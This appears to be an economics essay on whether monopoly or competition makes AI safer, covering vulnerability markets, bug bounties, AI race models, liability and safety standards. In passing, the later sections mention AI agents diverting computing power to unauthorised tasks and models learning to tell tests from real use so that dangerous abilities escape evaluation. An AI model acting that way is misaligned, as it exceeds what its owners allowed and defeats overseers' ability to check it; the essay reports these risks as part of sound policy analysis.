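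The buyers might try to protect themselves by agreeing not to pay. In the two-state case, a boycott would save them $18 million, but B would gain $1 million by breaking it if the seller offered B the tool for $4 million. A could prevent this by paying B $6 million to refuse. The seller could then offer to keep the tool if A paid it $5 million instead, saving A $1 million. But A and B could then both do better by returning to the boycott, with A paying B a smaller sum. Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that any such agreement can be undone by another deal that benefits those who make it, unless one buyer values the good so highly that everyone else's gains and losses hardly matter.

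Two competitors failed to cooperate when South Korea was buying high-speed trains. The French and German governments urged their national manufacturers to bid together against a Japanese consortium, but the manufacturers refused, even though a joint bid would have helped both. States have a remedy that companies lack, because they can ban a sale. If a seller threatens to sell to B unless A pays, a government ban on selling to B removes the threat, and A has no reason to pay.

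### Arming both sides

An AI model is easy to copy, so a seller can supply both A and B. In *War profiteering*, Vesperoni (2014) asks when an arms dealer will sell to both sides of a conflict. Suppose two sides are fighting over territory worth $100 million and would split it equally if neither had weapons. If only one side has weapons, it takes $80 million. If both sides have them, the weapons cancel out and the split is equal again.

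A dealer that sells to one side can charge $30 million, which is what that side gains. If the dealer sells to both, it can charge each of them $30 million, because refusing would cut a side's share from $50 million to $20 million. The dealer earns $60 million, minus the cost of the weapons, and the territory is divided as before. After paying, each side is left with $20 million, the same amount it would have if only the other side had weapons.

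Jehiel and colleagues' seller could collect the same $60 million without handing over any weapons, by threatening to arm the other side. Vesperoni's dealer doesn't need threats, because each side expects the other to buy. The two sides are equally badly off in both cases, but only Vesperoni's dealer delivers the weapons. An AI company looks more like Vesperoni's dealer if it can't make believable threats and can supply another customer at very little cost.

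Vesperoni proves that a dealer with low enough costs will always sell to both sides if their shares add up to the whole prize. The dealer may prefer a single customer if fighting destroys part of the prize, or if a third party holds the territory and any advantage over the other buyer brings total victory. Conflicts between attackers and defenders of computer systems often seem closer to the first case, since much of what a thief takes is what the victim loses. A company that sold the same hacking model to both sides could charge defenders more because attackers had it too.

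Many arms dealers have supplied both sides. The gunmakers of Liège armed both the Dutch rebels and Spain, and in the 1880s the Swedish firm Nordenfelt sold early submarines to both Greece and the Ottoman Empire. Vesperoni treats such sales as a sign that the seller wants money, because a seller with political aims would favour one side. But one of his own cases is an exception, in which the United States sold weapons to Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Israel to maintain a balance of power. The cases also provide little evidence about monopoly in particular, since Krupp, Armstrong and Remington were competitors and each sold to both Russia and the Ottoman Empire.

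### What a second seller changes

With one seller, a state that fears a sale can at least pay to stop it. A would pay up to $8 million to keep the tool from B, and a single seller would accept anything above the $5 million that B would offer. If two companies have the tool, A must pay both, and each will want at least $5 million because it could get that much from B if the other agreed not to sell. A would then have to pay at least $10 million to avoid a loss of $8 million, so it pays neither company and B gets the tool.

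Gheorghe argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) that buyers of nuclear technology play suppliers off against each other to get lower prices, better equipment and looser conditions. A supplier that insists on strict inspections risks losing the contract to one that doesn't.

India did this very successfully in the 1950s. It let Britain know that it was negotiating with France, and in 1955 Britain gave it the design for a better research reactor than France had offered, with more control over the technology. India also used Soviet interest to put pressure on the United States. The Americans had wanted to stop the spread of nuclear technology, but they decided that they would have more influence over the market if they sold the technology themselves. India refused international inspection of its imported facilities, and it used a Canadian reactor and American reprocessing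 technology to produce the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test.

The test persuaded the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate. From 1975 they organised the main exporters into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricted sales of equipment for making bomb material. Any member could block a transfer. By Gheorghe's count, seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, and two more did between 1975 and 1990. Between 1991 and 2014, North Korea acquired them and South Africa gave its weapons up.

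Ten cases are too few to show that the suppliers' group caused the slowdown. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came into force in 1970, and some states may have lost interest in the bomb. The records of India's negotiations are better evidence, because they show suppliers improving their offers for fear of losing the sale. Even so, they support only part of the case for monopoly. Having fewer independent sellers seems to make restraint easier, but the restraint came from governments that feared other countries getting nuclear weapons. A company that wanted only profit might use the same market power to sell to the same customers at higher prices.

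### Does a monopolist sell less harm?

An older argument for monopoly, which doesn't depend on threats or payments from bystanders, is that a monopolist sells less, and this is an advantage when the product is harmful. *Cap and Trade Policies in the Presence of Monopoly and Distortionary Taxation* (Fullerton and Metcalf, 2002) recounts that James Buchanan made this argument about polluting industries in 1969. Wanting a high price leads a polluting monopolist to make too little, while ignoring the pollution leads it to make too much, so its output could be too high, too low or about right.

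Take a product that costs almost nothing to supply, where the price must fall by $1 to sell each extra unit and reaches zero at 100 units. Competing firms sell all 100. A monopolist that sells Q units earns Q(100 − Q), which is greatest at 50 units and a price of $50. If each unit does h dollars of harm to outsiders, the net benefit to society is

100Q − Q²/2 − hQ

This comes to 5,000 − 100h under competition and 3,750 − 50h under monopoly. Monopoly is better once the harm exceeds $25 per unit.

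| Harm per unit | Units a planner would sell | Net benefit under planner | Under competition (100 units) | Under monopoly (50 units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $3,750 |
| $25 | 75 | $2,813 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| $50 | 50 | $1,250 | $0 | $1,250 |
| $100 | 0 | $0 | −$5,000 | −$1,250 |

The monopolist sells 50 units however harmful they are, so it matches the planner only by coincidence when the harm is $50. When the harm is $100, the product should not be on sale at all, and the monopolist only does less damage than competing firms would. O'Reilly's *17.4 Market Structure and Externalities* states the textbook rule that competing firms always produce too much of a harmful by-product, while a monopoly may produce too much or too little.

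The usual remedy for pollution, a tax equal to the harm, can therefore backfire under a monopoly. With harm of $25 per unit, the tax would cut competitive output from 100 units to the planner's 75, but it would cut the monopolist's output from 50 to 37.5, even further below the planner's level. Making an AI monopolist pay for all the damage its AI does could likewise reduce output that is already too low, if the damage were small and the benefits to users were large.

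Buchanan's argument works only if each unit does the same harm whoever makes it. *Environmental Protection, Consumer Awareness, Product Characteristics, and Market Power* (Boyer, Mahenc and Moreaux, 2007) models a monopolist that chooses how much pollution each unit causes. The monopolist takes account of the damage to its own customers, because they will pay more for a cleaner product, but ignores the damage to everyone else. It can therefore both sell too little and pollute too much. By the same logic, an AI company has a good commercial reason to stop its model leaking customers' files, but a much weaker one to stop customers using the model to harm other people. In the example above, the monopolist would do more total damage than competing firms if each of its units were more than twice as harmful as theirs.

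Boyer and colleagues also find that a limit on pollution per unit raises the monopolist's price, but the cleaner product always attracts at least as many customers. If AI customers value safety similarly, a government could require a less dangerous model without reducing access.

The monopolist might not restrict its sales. It sells only 50 units because it has to offer everyone the same price. If it could charge each customer the most that customer would pay, it would sell all 100, as competing firms do. AI companies already charge different customers different prices, though not nearly that precisely.

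High prices also deter the customers with the least to gain, who may not be the most dangerous. Suppose ten of the 100 potential customers are criminals and each customer would buy one unit. If the criminals expect to make the most money from the product, all ten will still buy it at the monopolist's price, while the number of legitimate customers falls from 90 to 40. If the criminals are amateurs with little to gain, none of them will buy it.

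## Withholding or leaking knowledge of weaknesses

A company whose AI finds flaws in other people's software can make money by selling knowledge of those flaws, without selling access to the AI. Suppose it finds a flaw in a popular email program and tells only its subscribers, who switch off the faulty feature until a repair arrives. They pay for that protection. If the company instead tells the program's maker, and the maker sends every user a repair, this does the most good but leaves nobody with a reason to subscribe.

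The vaccine seller had a milder version of this problem, because its price fell as more people were protected. A seller of warnings can get around it by letting attackers learn about the flaw once its own customers are safe, which increases the danger to people who haven't paid.

Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, worked out when this would be profitable. Firms such as iDefense had begun buying details of software flaws from independent researchers and passing them to subscribers. Before that, researchers had mostly reported flaws for free to the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which told the software's maker, waited for a fix and then warned the public.

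### Why a leak raises the price

In the model, an honest finder and an attacker look for the same flaw. If the attacker finds it first, everyone suffers, including subscribers. If the honest finder finds it first, she sells the details to the company, which warns its subscribers. If the company then keeps the details from attackers, non-subscribers suffer only when the attacker later finds the flaw independently. If it leaks the details, non-subscribers always suffer.

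Let a be the chance that the finder would discover the flaw at some point in the software's life, and b the chance that the attacker would. Each is equally likely to do so at any moment. A subscription then prevents an attack with probability

ab/2 if the company doesn't leak

a(1 − b/2) if it does

If the company keeps the flaw secret, a subscription helps only when both the company and the attacker would discover the flaw and the company does so first. If the company leaks it, a subscription helps whenever the company discovers the flaw first, even if the attacker would never have found it alone. Suppose the company has a 50% chance of discovering the flaw (a), the attacker has a 40% chance (b), and each is equally likely to be first if both discover it. The subscription then has a 10% chance of helping without a leak and a 40% chance with one. A user who would lose $1,000 in an attack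 would therefore pay up to $100 for a subscription if the company keeps the secret, and up to $400 if the company leaks it.

Leaking multiplies the value of a subscription by (2 − b)/b. This is greater than one unless the attacker is certain to find the flaw anyway, so the monopolist in the model gains from misusing what it knows.

Kannan and Telang assume that a few users would lose a lot in an attack and many would lose little. If losses range from nothing to $900 and average $300, then under their assumptions the company earns the most by charging a price that one third of users will pay, with or without a leak. That price is $40 without a leak and $160 with one. The leak therefore quadruples the company's revenue without bringing in extra subscribers, so it protects nobody new.

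The table compares the two kinds of seller with two kinds of public body. Both public bodies warn everyone safely and for free, but one relies on volunteers, who have a 10% chance of finding the flaw, while the other pays its finders, who have a 50% chance, the same as the seller's.

| | Users warned | Losses from attacks | Subscription fees | Total cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the attacker looks | None | $120 | $0 | $120 |
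| Seller that leaks | One third | $126 | $53 | $179 |
| Seller that keeps the secret | One third | $99 | $13 | $112 |
| Public body with volunteers | All | $114 | $0 | $114 |
| Public body that pays finders | All | $90 | $0 | $90 |

These figures are averages over all users. They leave out the finders' rewards, which the seller pays from its fees and the public body pays from taxes.

The company that leaks leaves users worse off than if no honest person had looked for the flaw. Paying finders more would make things even worse for non-subscribers, because the company would have more flaws to leak. The company that keeps the secret does slightly better than the volunteers here, but would do worse if their chance of success rose above about 13%.

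The example holds the attacker's effort fixed. In the full model, a higher reward makes the finder work harder and discourages the attacker, who is now less likely to find the flaw first. Even so, Kannan and Telang find that users are almost always worse off with an unregulated seller than with a volunteer system, and can be worse off even if the volunteers never report anything. The exceptions fall within a small range of assumptions.

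### The case for a publicly funded intermediary

The publicly funded body gets the benefit of paying finders without charging users, so it prices nobody out of protection and has no subscriptions that leaks could make more valuable. In the example, it does better than the volunteer system as long as the rewards cost taxpayers less than $24 per user. If volunteers already report enough flaws, the best reward in the model is zero and the two public systems become the same. Kannan and Telang suggest that public recognition could partly replace payment.

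This result follows partly from the model's assumptions that the public body wants to minimise total losses and knows what reward will do so. A real agency might set the reward badly or act slowly. The comparison more convincingly explains what goes wrong with the private seller, which has to keep most people unprotected to charge the rest.

The case against the seller also depends on several assumptions. There must be only one seller, the law must not punish leaks, and subscribers must not pass on the warnings they have paid for. Leaks must reach attackers but not the users who could have protected themselves. Users must also realise that staying outside the service has become more dangerous, or they won't pay more to join.

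The assumption of a single seller is more realistic than it looks. A flaw costs the same to buy no matter how many subscribers share the cost, so the company with the most subscribers can outbid its rivals. The same reasoning applies to an AI company that spends a fortune training a model and can then search each additional program cheaply. The assumption that the seller has no other business to lose fits an AI company least well.

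### What happened when companies bought flaws

If companies that buy flaws leaked them, attackers should have exploited those flaws more often than other flaws. Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, looked for this in 2.4 billion alerts from 2006 and 2007. The alerts came from systems that watch network traffic for known attack patterns at 960 clients of a security company.

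Attackers exploited 153 of the 1,252 flaws in the main comparison. They were no more likely to exploit flaws disclosed by iDefense or its competitor, the Zero Day Initiative, than flaws disclosed in other ways. In the first week after disclosure, the estimated risk of exploitation was 73% lower for flaws the two companies disclosed. But attackers exploited only 39 flaws that quickly, and chance alone could produce a difference this large nearly one time in ten. There is firmer evidence on attack volume. Flaws the two companies disclosed set off about 28% fewer alerts a day.

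These results are evidence against the idea that companies dealing in flaws routinely leak them. They are weaker evidence about a monopolist, because two companies were competing to buy flaws. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, also notes that both companies told the software's maker about a flaw and kept the details confidential, for about four months at the Zero Day Initiative and six at iDefense. They acted like the seller who keeps the secret in the model.

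A company can also reveal a flaw by accident. When it gives customers a pattern for detecting an attack, attackers may work backwards from the pattern to the flaw. Ransbotham and colleagues found that the risk of exploitation was more than twice as high for flaws that already had such a pattern when they became public. Security companies may write patterns first for the flaws they expect attackers to use, which would also explain this result. But if the patterns do reveal flaws, an honest company could endanger everyone else by protecting its own customers before a repair exists.

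### Liability, reputation and rediscovery

When Kannan and Telang wrote, a company faced no legal liability for leaking a flaw. Making it liable would help, especially if it had to compensate the victims rather than pay a fine. In the example, leaking brings in an extra $40 per user and does about $27 of extra damage to non-subscribers, so a fine equal to the damage wouldn't stop it. But people who expect compensation won't pay much to avoid the harm, so leaking would stop being profitable once victims expected to recover about 70% of their losses. Victims would have to prove where the attacker got the information, though, and the attacker might have found the flaw alone.

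Reputation may discourage leaks more than the law does. A company that reports flaws deals with the same software makers repeatedly, and they will stop cooperating if its reports keep ending up with criminals. The company in the example would keep the secret if a leak put at risk more than $40 of other business per user.

But reputation protects much less against silence than against leaks. A leak can cause a visible wave of attacks, while outsiders can't tell a flaw that a company found and never reported from one it never found. A company that cares about its reputation might therefore never leak anything and still leave two thirds of users without a warning.

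If an independent researcher also discovers the flaw and reports it to the maker, the maker can repair it for everyone, and the subscription becomes worthless. A company that expects this soon gains little by keeping the flaw secret. But others are least likely to discover the flaw when the company's monopoly is strongest.

When attackers are more likely to find a flaw on their own, a company has less reason to leak it but more reason to sell warnings instead of giving them away. If the attacker's chance of finding the flaw doubles from 40% to 80%, the value of a subscription to those warnings also doubles when the company keeps the secret, but a leak then raises that value by half instead of quadrupling it.

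### How quickly software makers respond

A secret flaw stays dangerous until the software's maker repairs it, so the harm from withholding also depends on how quickly the maker acts. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, compared repair times for flaws shared by different numbers of makers. Makers responded faster when competitors had the same flaw, and also when companies in unrelated markets had it.

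Two pressures could explain this. Customers can compare a slow maker with a faster competitor, and the first company to publish a repair, whether or not it is a competitor, shows attackers where to look in other companies' software. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005), an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, estimated that competition brought a repair forward by 52 days on average, and the threat of disclosure by 24 days.

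Jo found nearly the opposite for web browsers. Across 586 flaws reported between 2007 and 2016, makers released fixes about five days sooner when they had one fewer competitor. But browsers with more than 40% or 50% of the market tended to get slower fixes. Three quarters of the flaws were in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, so the results may reflect changes at one company over time more than the effects of competition in general.

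Jo attributes this to browsers being free and competing on quality. In the model, a company with no competitors spends nothing on security because it already has all the users. Spending per company is highest with two competitors and falls as more join, because each has fewer users to gain. The two lines of research reach different conclusions about whether a fifth competitor helps, but neither gives much reason to trust a dominant company to repair flaws quickly.

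### When the software maker buys the secret

Many software makers run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report flaws privately. A company that finds a flaw may therefore also be able to sell that knowledge to the software's maker, which can repair the flaw for everybody. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models a maker that sets its bounties before honest researchers and criminals race to find flaws. In the model, the best bounty for a serious flaw rises by 50 cents for every extra dollar that a break-in would cost the maker, and falls by 50 cents for every dollar's worth of recognition that researchers get from reporting.

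In this model, a bounty programme raises the maker's profit whenever it is worth offering. It helps honest researchers win more of the races, and it replaces some large losses from break-ins with smaller bounty payments. The programme also requires researchers to keep a flaw secret while the maker works on a repair. This keeps the details from criminals, but until then users don't learn that they should take precautions.

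The maker sets the bounty according to its own losses, which include lost customers and legal costs but not everything its users suffer. In the basic version of the model, it also releases its software earlier, with more flaws, because the programme makes those flaws less costly to it. Gal-Or and colleagues warn that this may not happen if the maker is slow to check reports and repair flaws. They also don't calculate whether users end up better off. A bounty gives an AI company a good reason not to leak a weakness, but the company still controls the secret and may prefer to repair the flaw quietly rather than give an early warning.

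### When AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

In all these models, finding the flaw is the hard part. AI makes flaws easier to find and can help write repairs, but people often still have to check that a report is right and that the repair doesn't break anything else. Gal-Or and colleagues point out that AI can shorten one part of this process while adding work to another.

The extra work has already disrupted bounty programmes. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, report that the queue of reports at one platform, Bugcrowd, grew by 334% in three weeks. The developers of curl, a tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. Many of these reports were poor, so their number is better evidence that there are too few people to check them than that real flaws have increased sharply.

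Some platforms now require a working demonstration of each reported flaw, limit the number of reports or require a deposit. Attackers don't submit reports, so these rules burden only the people trying to help. In a numerical example from Oyama and colleagues, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If checking reports cost nothing, this would raise the software maker's costs by 9%, because criminals would find more of the flaws first. The rules save the maker money only if reports are expensive enough to check.

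A company with a much better AI could send accurate reports of flaws and still overwhelm the people who must fix them. Suppose it finds 100 flaws in a product in one day, and the product's maker can repair ten a week. Each week, attackers have a 1% chance of discovering each unrepaired flaw. Ten of the flaws would each cause $10 million of damage, and the other 90 would each cause $1 million. The expected damage is about $6.4 million if the maker repairs the ten worst flaws first, and about $14.5 million if it repairs them last.

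Even an honest company has to decide which flaws to report first, and whether to help some users protect themselves while others wait. It can't warn the public about all 100 flaws without also telling attackers, and sending them all to the maker at once doesn't speed up repairs. Anthropic made one such choice with Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Mythos. Any such choice divides users into those who know about the flaws and those who don't, much as a subscription does, even if nobody pays.

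A company seeking profit will still be tempted to start with the software its largest customers use, even if repairing other software might prevent more harm. A publicly funded intermediary could set priorities by expected damage, including damage to people who would never have been customers. The intermediary in Kannan and Telang's model pays only for the discovery of flaws. When AI can find flaws cheaply, paying people to check and repair them may protect more users than paying for another discovery.

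## Safety spending by one firm and by firms in a race

A company can also endanger people by releasing an AI system that it hasn't made safe, and the main argument for monopoly is based on this danger. Safety work takes time and money, and a company with rivals close behind may skip some of it to stay ahead. A company without rivals can be careful without losing its lead. If so, breaking up a monopoly would make disasters more likely.

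### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts this argument into mathematical form. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

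Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little. The teams also differ from ordinary competitors in how much they mind losing. Their enmity, e, is 0 if they don't care who builds the AI and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for them as a disaster. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of

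s = μ / (en)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity between the two teams would remove the risk altogether.

More competitors don't always increase the danger. If each team knows only its own skill, the least skilled teams take the fewest safety precautions, and they rarely win against many opponents. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

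The model is less informative about monopoly than it looks, because safety's only drawback for the teams is that it slows them down. A team without rivals would therefore choose complete safety. Real companies have to pay for testing, security and research, so even a monopolist has a reason to spend less on safety.

### When greater danger restrains a race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) examine when rivals would hold back. They model two countries, such as the United States and China, that each decide whether to rush the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most tasks. Rushing improves a country's chance of being first, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would harm both countries.

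Suppose that being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a country that rushes alone has a 75% chance of winning instead of 50%. Rushing alone then raises its expected payoff by 20, before subtracting the harm that rushing does to both countries. If that harm is less than 20 for each country, both rush. If it is greater, neither wants to be the first to rush. But this restraint depends on trust, because once one country rushes, both suffer the harm anyway, and the other only lowers its own chance of winning by holding back.

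*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a developer that decides whether to release AGI by comparing the result with what would happen if its rival released AGI instead. In the model, a catastrophe would hurt both developers equally, whoever caused it, so it cancels out of the comparison.

Suppose releasing the AI costs 10, it has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each developer 100. If the winner takes the whole prize, the formulas give these results:

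| | Lowest value of the AI at which release goes ahead | The same if a catastrophe costs each developer 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer racing a rival | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Developer with no rival able to release | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Planner counting both developers' losses | 62.5 | 112.5 |

Tan calls the range between the first two rows the "suicide region". In this range, developers release the AI even though they expect to lose by doing so, because they would lose more if their rival released it. Doubling the damage from a catastrophe widens this range but does not delay the race.

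The two models differ on whether greater danger can restrain rivals. Tan attributes this to timing. In Abraham and colleagues' model, countries choose before the race has begun, while in Tan's the race is already under way. Tan's model is therefore pessimistic partly because it assumes the two developers will not both wait.

Fear of a catastrophe can even speed up the race. Suppose a developer believes its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. With the numbers above, the developer would be willing to release an AI worth nothing, because it thinks releasing first makes everyone safer.

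Root (2026) adds the possibility of sabotage in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND. The United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but in the basic model each sabotages the other. Growing risks to both could create the conditions for cooperation. Models of countries apply imperfectly to companies, which can merge, go bankrupt or be taken to court. But a company with no rivals at home may still be in a race between countries.

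Tan believes the race is already eroding safety, and points to OpenAI, which disbanded a safety team in May 2024 after the team's two leaders resigned. Some researchers who left OpenAI that year complained that it was putting release schedules ahead of safety. This is good evidence of pressure inside one company, but it doesn't show that the company would have been more careful without rivals, since a monopolist also earns money sooner by releasing sooner. Competing companies have also adopted more safety policies. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, twelve of them published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models.

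### A race, a monopoly and a planner compared

Suppose a company building a powerful AI chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The chance of disaster is 0.1(1 − s)², and safety costs 5s. The AI is worth 100 to the company if there is no disaster. Society has 1,000 at stake, including the company's 100, and a disaster destroys all of it.

A monopolist chooses s to maximise

100[1 − 0.1(1 − s)²] − 5s

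The firm adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it saves, which happens when 20(1 − s) = 5, or s = 0.75. A planner does the same calculation with 1,000 in place of 100 and chooses s = 0.975.

Now suppose two companies race for the prize. Company i wins with probability ½ + 0.1(sⱼ − sᵢ), where sᵢ is its own safety level and sⱼ is its rival's, so the less careful company is more likely to win. Both pay for their safety work whether they win or not. If both safety levels are zero, a company that raises its level by 0.01 spends 0.05 and loses about 0.09 because it is less likely to win. It saves only about 0.10 in expected losses from a disaster, because the other company wins half the time. Each company does best with zero safety regardless of what its rival chooses, so both choose zero.

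| | Safety level | Chance of disaster | Expected loss from disaster | Cost of safety | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 10% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Monopoly | 0.75 | 0.625% | 6.25 | 3.75 | 10 |
| Planner | 0.975 | 0.00625% | 0.06 | 4.88 | 4.94 |

The monopolist takes 100 times the risk the planner would, but replacing the race with a monopoly removes about 95% of the avoidable loss. The improvement comes partly from ending the contest for speed and partly from giving one company the whole prize. If cutting safety didn't help a company win, two companies with equal chances would each choose 0.5, and the risk would be 2.5%.

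### Why self-interest stops short

The monopolist in the example is careful only because a disaster would destroy its prize. If a disaster hurt other people but left the company's profits intact, the monopolist would spend nothing on safety, just like the racing companies. Many kinds of misuse seem to fit this case, because the company still gets its fee when a criminal uses the AI against a stranger.

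Even when the company shares in the disaster, it ignores losses beyond its own. If society had 1,000,000 at stake instead of 1,000, the monopolist would still choose 0.75, and the expected loss from disaster would rise from 6.25 to about 6,250. A monopolist with little to lose would spend less on safety, and nothing if the prize were worth 25 or less.

The law normally reinforces this indifference. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose their investment but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. A company worth 300 therefore has the same financial reason to avoid a disaster that costs 300 as to avoid one that costs 300 billion. Customers can punish carelessness by leaving, but outsiders, such as Hugging Face in the break-in, can't.

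Competing companies have a further reason to neglect risks they share. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* describes a shared loss that becomes more likely as AI agents divert more computing power to tasks their owners never authorised. Each investor treats the probability of this loss as fixed, because one small company's AI hardly affects it. A monopolist that supplied most of the AI in use could not reasonably ignore its own effect on that probability.

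### Safety that customers pay for

Some safety failures hurt the business using the AI but are not disasters. For example, a travel agency's chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this kind of failure with one AI provider and several competing client firms. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each client. The clients can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Accidents cost the clients money but don't directly cost the provider anything.

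The provider still has a reason to invest, because clients will pay more for a safer model. But it pays for the safety work before it negotiates, and the clients keep part of the gain. Suppose the provider gets half the gain through a flat subscription fee, and 100 items of its general training data do as much good as ten items of a client's own data. As long as the clients also do some safety work, the provider will collect about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's combined profit. The clients would all benefit from jointly paying the provider to do more, but separate negotiations don't produce that deal.

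The clients have the opposite tendency. A safer product helps a client partly by taking customers from its competitors, which is a gain for the client but not for the industry. When clients are adding their own safety data, the ratio between the total amount behind each client's model and the amount that would maximise the industry's profit is

[(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)]^(1/(1+β))

where m is the number of clients, γ measures how similar their products are, and β measures how quickly extra data reduces accidents. With five clients, γ at 0.5 and β at 1, each model has about 53% more safety data behind it than the industry optimum.

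That doesn't mean it is too safe. If the calculation also includes what consumers gain from cheaper and more plentiful products, the clients in this case invest about 3% too little, even before counting direct harm to consumers. The clients also make up for what the provider leaves undone, so its neglect makes safety more expensive without necessarily reducing it. They can do this only for faults they can fix, and a fault in a shared model may affect all of them at once.

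Whether the provider is a monopolist makes little difference to safety spending in this model. A second provider, or the threat of one, gives clients a better alternative and lowers their fees. It doesn't change how much more they will pay for a safer AI model, so safety spending stays the same. But Tsoy deliberately excludes catastrophic risks, and nobody in the model gains by releasing first, so the results don't rule out a dangerous race over more powerful systems. They do suggest that the case for monopoly is weak when failures are frequent, visible and costly to the customers who choose the product.

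### Making companies pay for disasters

A natural correction is to make the company that causes a disaster compensate everyone it harms. In the three-way example, outsiders lose 900. If the company has to pay all of it, its total stake rises to 1,000 and a monopolist chooses the planner's level of safety. Liability also changes the race:

| Damages the company pays after a disaster | Chance of disaster under monopoly | Chance of disaster in a race |
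|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625% | 10% |
| 200 | 0.07% | 2.3% |
| 900 | 0.00625% | 0.2% |

Racing companies that face full liability are safer than a monopolist that pays no damages. Damages of about 485 would be enough to make the two equally safe. So even if monopoly is safer under existing law, changing the law could do more good than preserving the monopoly.

In the middle row, a company that can pay only 200 will act as if the damage were 200, however much a court awards. Tan proposes taking the money in advance, through a deposit or bond that the developer forfeits if it releases AGI without an independent safety certificate. The penalty has to depend on the release rather than on a catastrophe, because the worst catastrophes would leave nobody to collect it.

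In the earlier example with a catastrophe that costs each developer 100, a liability of 200 would make a racing developer wait until the AI was worth 62.5, as the planner would. Tan admits that no company or country could post enough money to cover a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still help, since one of 50 would raise the threshold from 12.5 to 25. But in this calculation the developer loses its deposit only if its AI is unsafe, so the scheme works as described only if the certifier can tell safe AI from unsafe AI.

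Tan also proposes making it less bad to lose by having the developers agree in advance to share the prize. If the loser were to get 40%, the threshold would also rise to 62.5. An equal split would remove any reason to race. The winner would have to honor the agreement even though it no longer needed the loser.

Tsoy finds that, for everyday failures, moving part of the clients' existing liability to the provider doesn't change safety spending or profits, because the provider raises its fees. Adding new liability increases safety spending if that spending can prevent most of the harm. If much of the harm is unavoidable, the extra cost makes the business less profitable and can reduce safety spending.

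### Minimum safety standards

A minimum safety standard doesn't depend on what a company can afford to pay after a disaster. If the law required a safety level of 0.9 in the three-way example, the monopolist and the racing companies would all choose 0.9. The risk would be 0.1% in either case, so a monopoly would no longer be safer than a race.

The racing companies would benefit too. Without a standard, each expects a profit of 45. With both at 0.9, each expects about 45.5, because neither can gain ground by being careless and the prize is more likely to survive. Any common standard above zero and short of complete safety would leave both companies better off than the race, so a company could support regulation for reasons other than keeping out competitors.

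A standard is weaker if it binds only one of the companies. If the domestic company has to choose 0.9 and a foreign rival chooses zero, the rival wins 59% of the time and the chance of disaster is about 5.9%, still much lower than 10%. But the domestic company's expected profit falls to about 36.5, and it will probably argue that the standard lets its rival win.

In Tsoy's model, minimum standards for the provider or the clients never reduce total safety, but a standard for the provider may not increase it. Clients that do their own safety work cut back as the provider does more, so the total rises only once the provider alone supplies more safety than it and the clients previously did together. A very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market or lead clients not to use the AI. Tsoy notes that weak standards could reduce safety in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues,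 which had only one client and different assumptions about costs.

These calculations assume that a regulator can measure safety and enforce the rule, which is the hardest part for advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. They also find no established way to check a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. Most risk management is voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law.

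Requiring more checks may not be enough even when the checks work. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, companies can pay for verification that discourages their AI agents from diverting computing power. If they all do, more AI does useful work, which raises the demand for workers and therefore wages. Higher wages make useful work less profitable, which partly restores the agents' incentive to divert computing power. A small shift of spending from new AI capacity to verification can still make people better off, but only if companies make it together. This is an argument for a rule covering both how much AI capacity companies build and how well they check it.

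### A monopolist that expects company

The monopolist in the three-way example can take as long as it likes. Suppose instead that a new competitor might overtake it while it works on safety, and that the chance of this rises steadily with the monopolist's safety level. If complete safety would give the competitor a 5% chance of winning the prize, the monopolist cuts its safety level from 0.75 to about 0.49, and the risk from its AI rises from 0.6% to 2.6%. If that chance is 10%, the monopolist chooses a safety level of about 0.26, and the risk is 5.5%. If it is one in six or higher, the monopolist spends nothing on safety, and its AI is as dangerous as those of the companies in the race.

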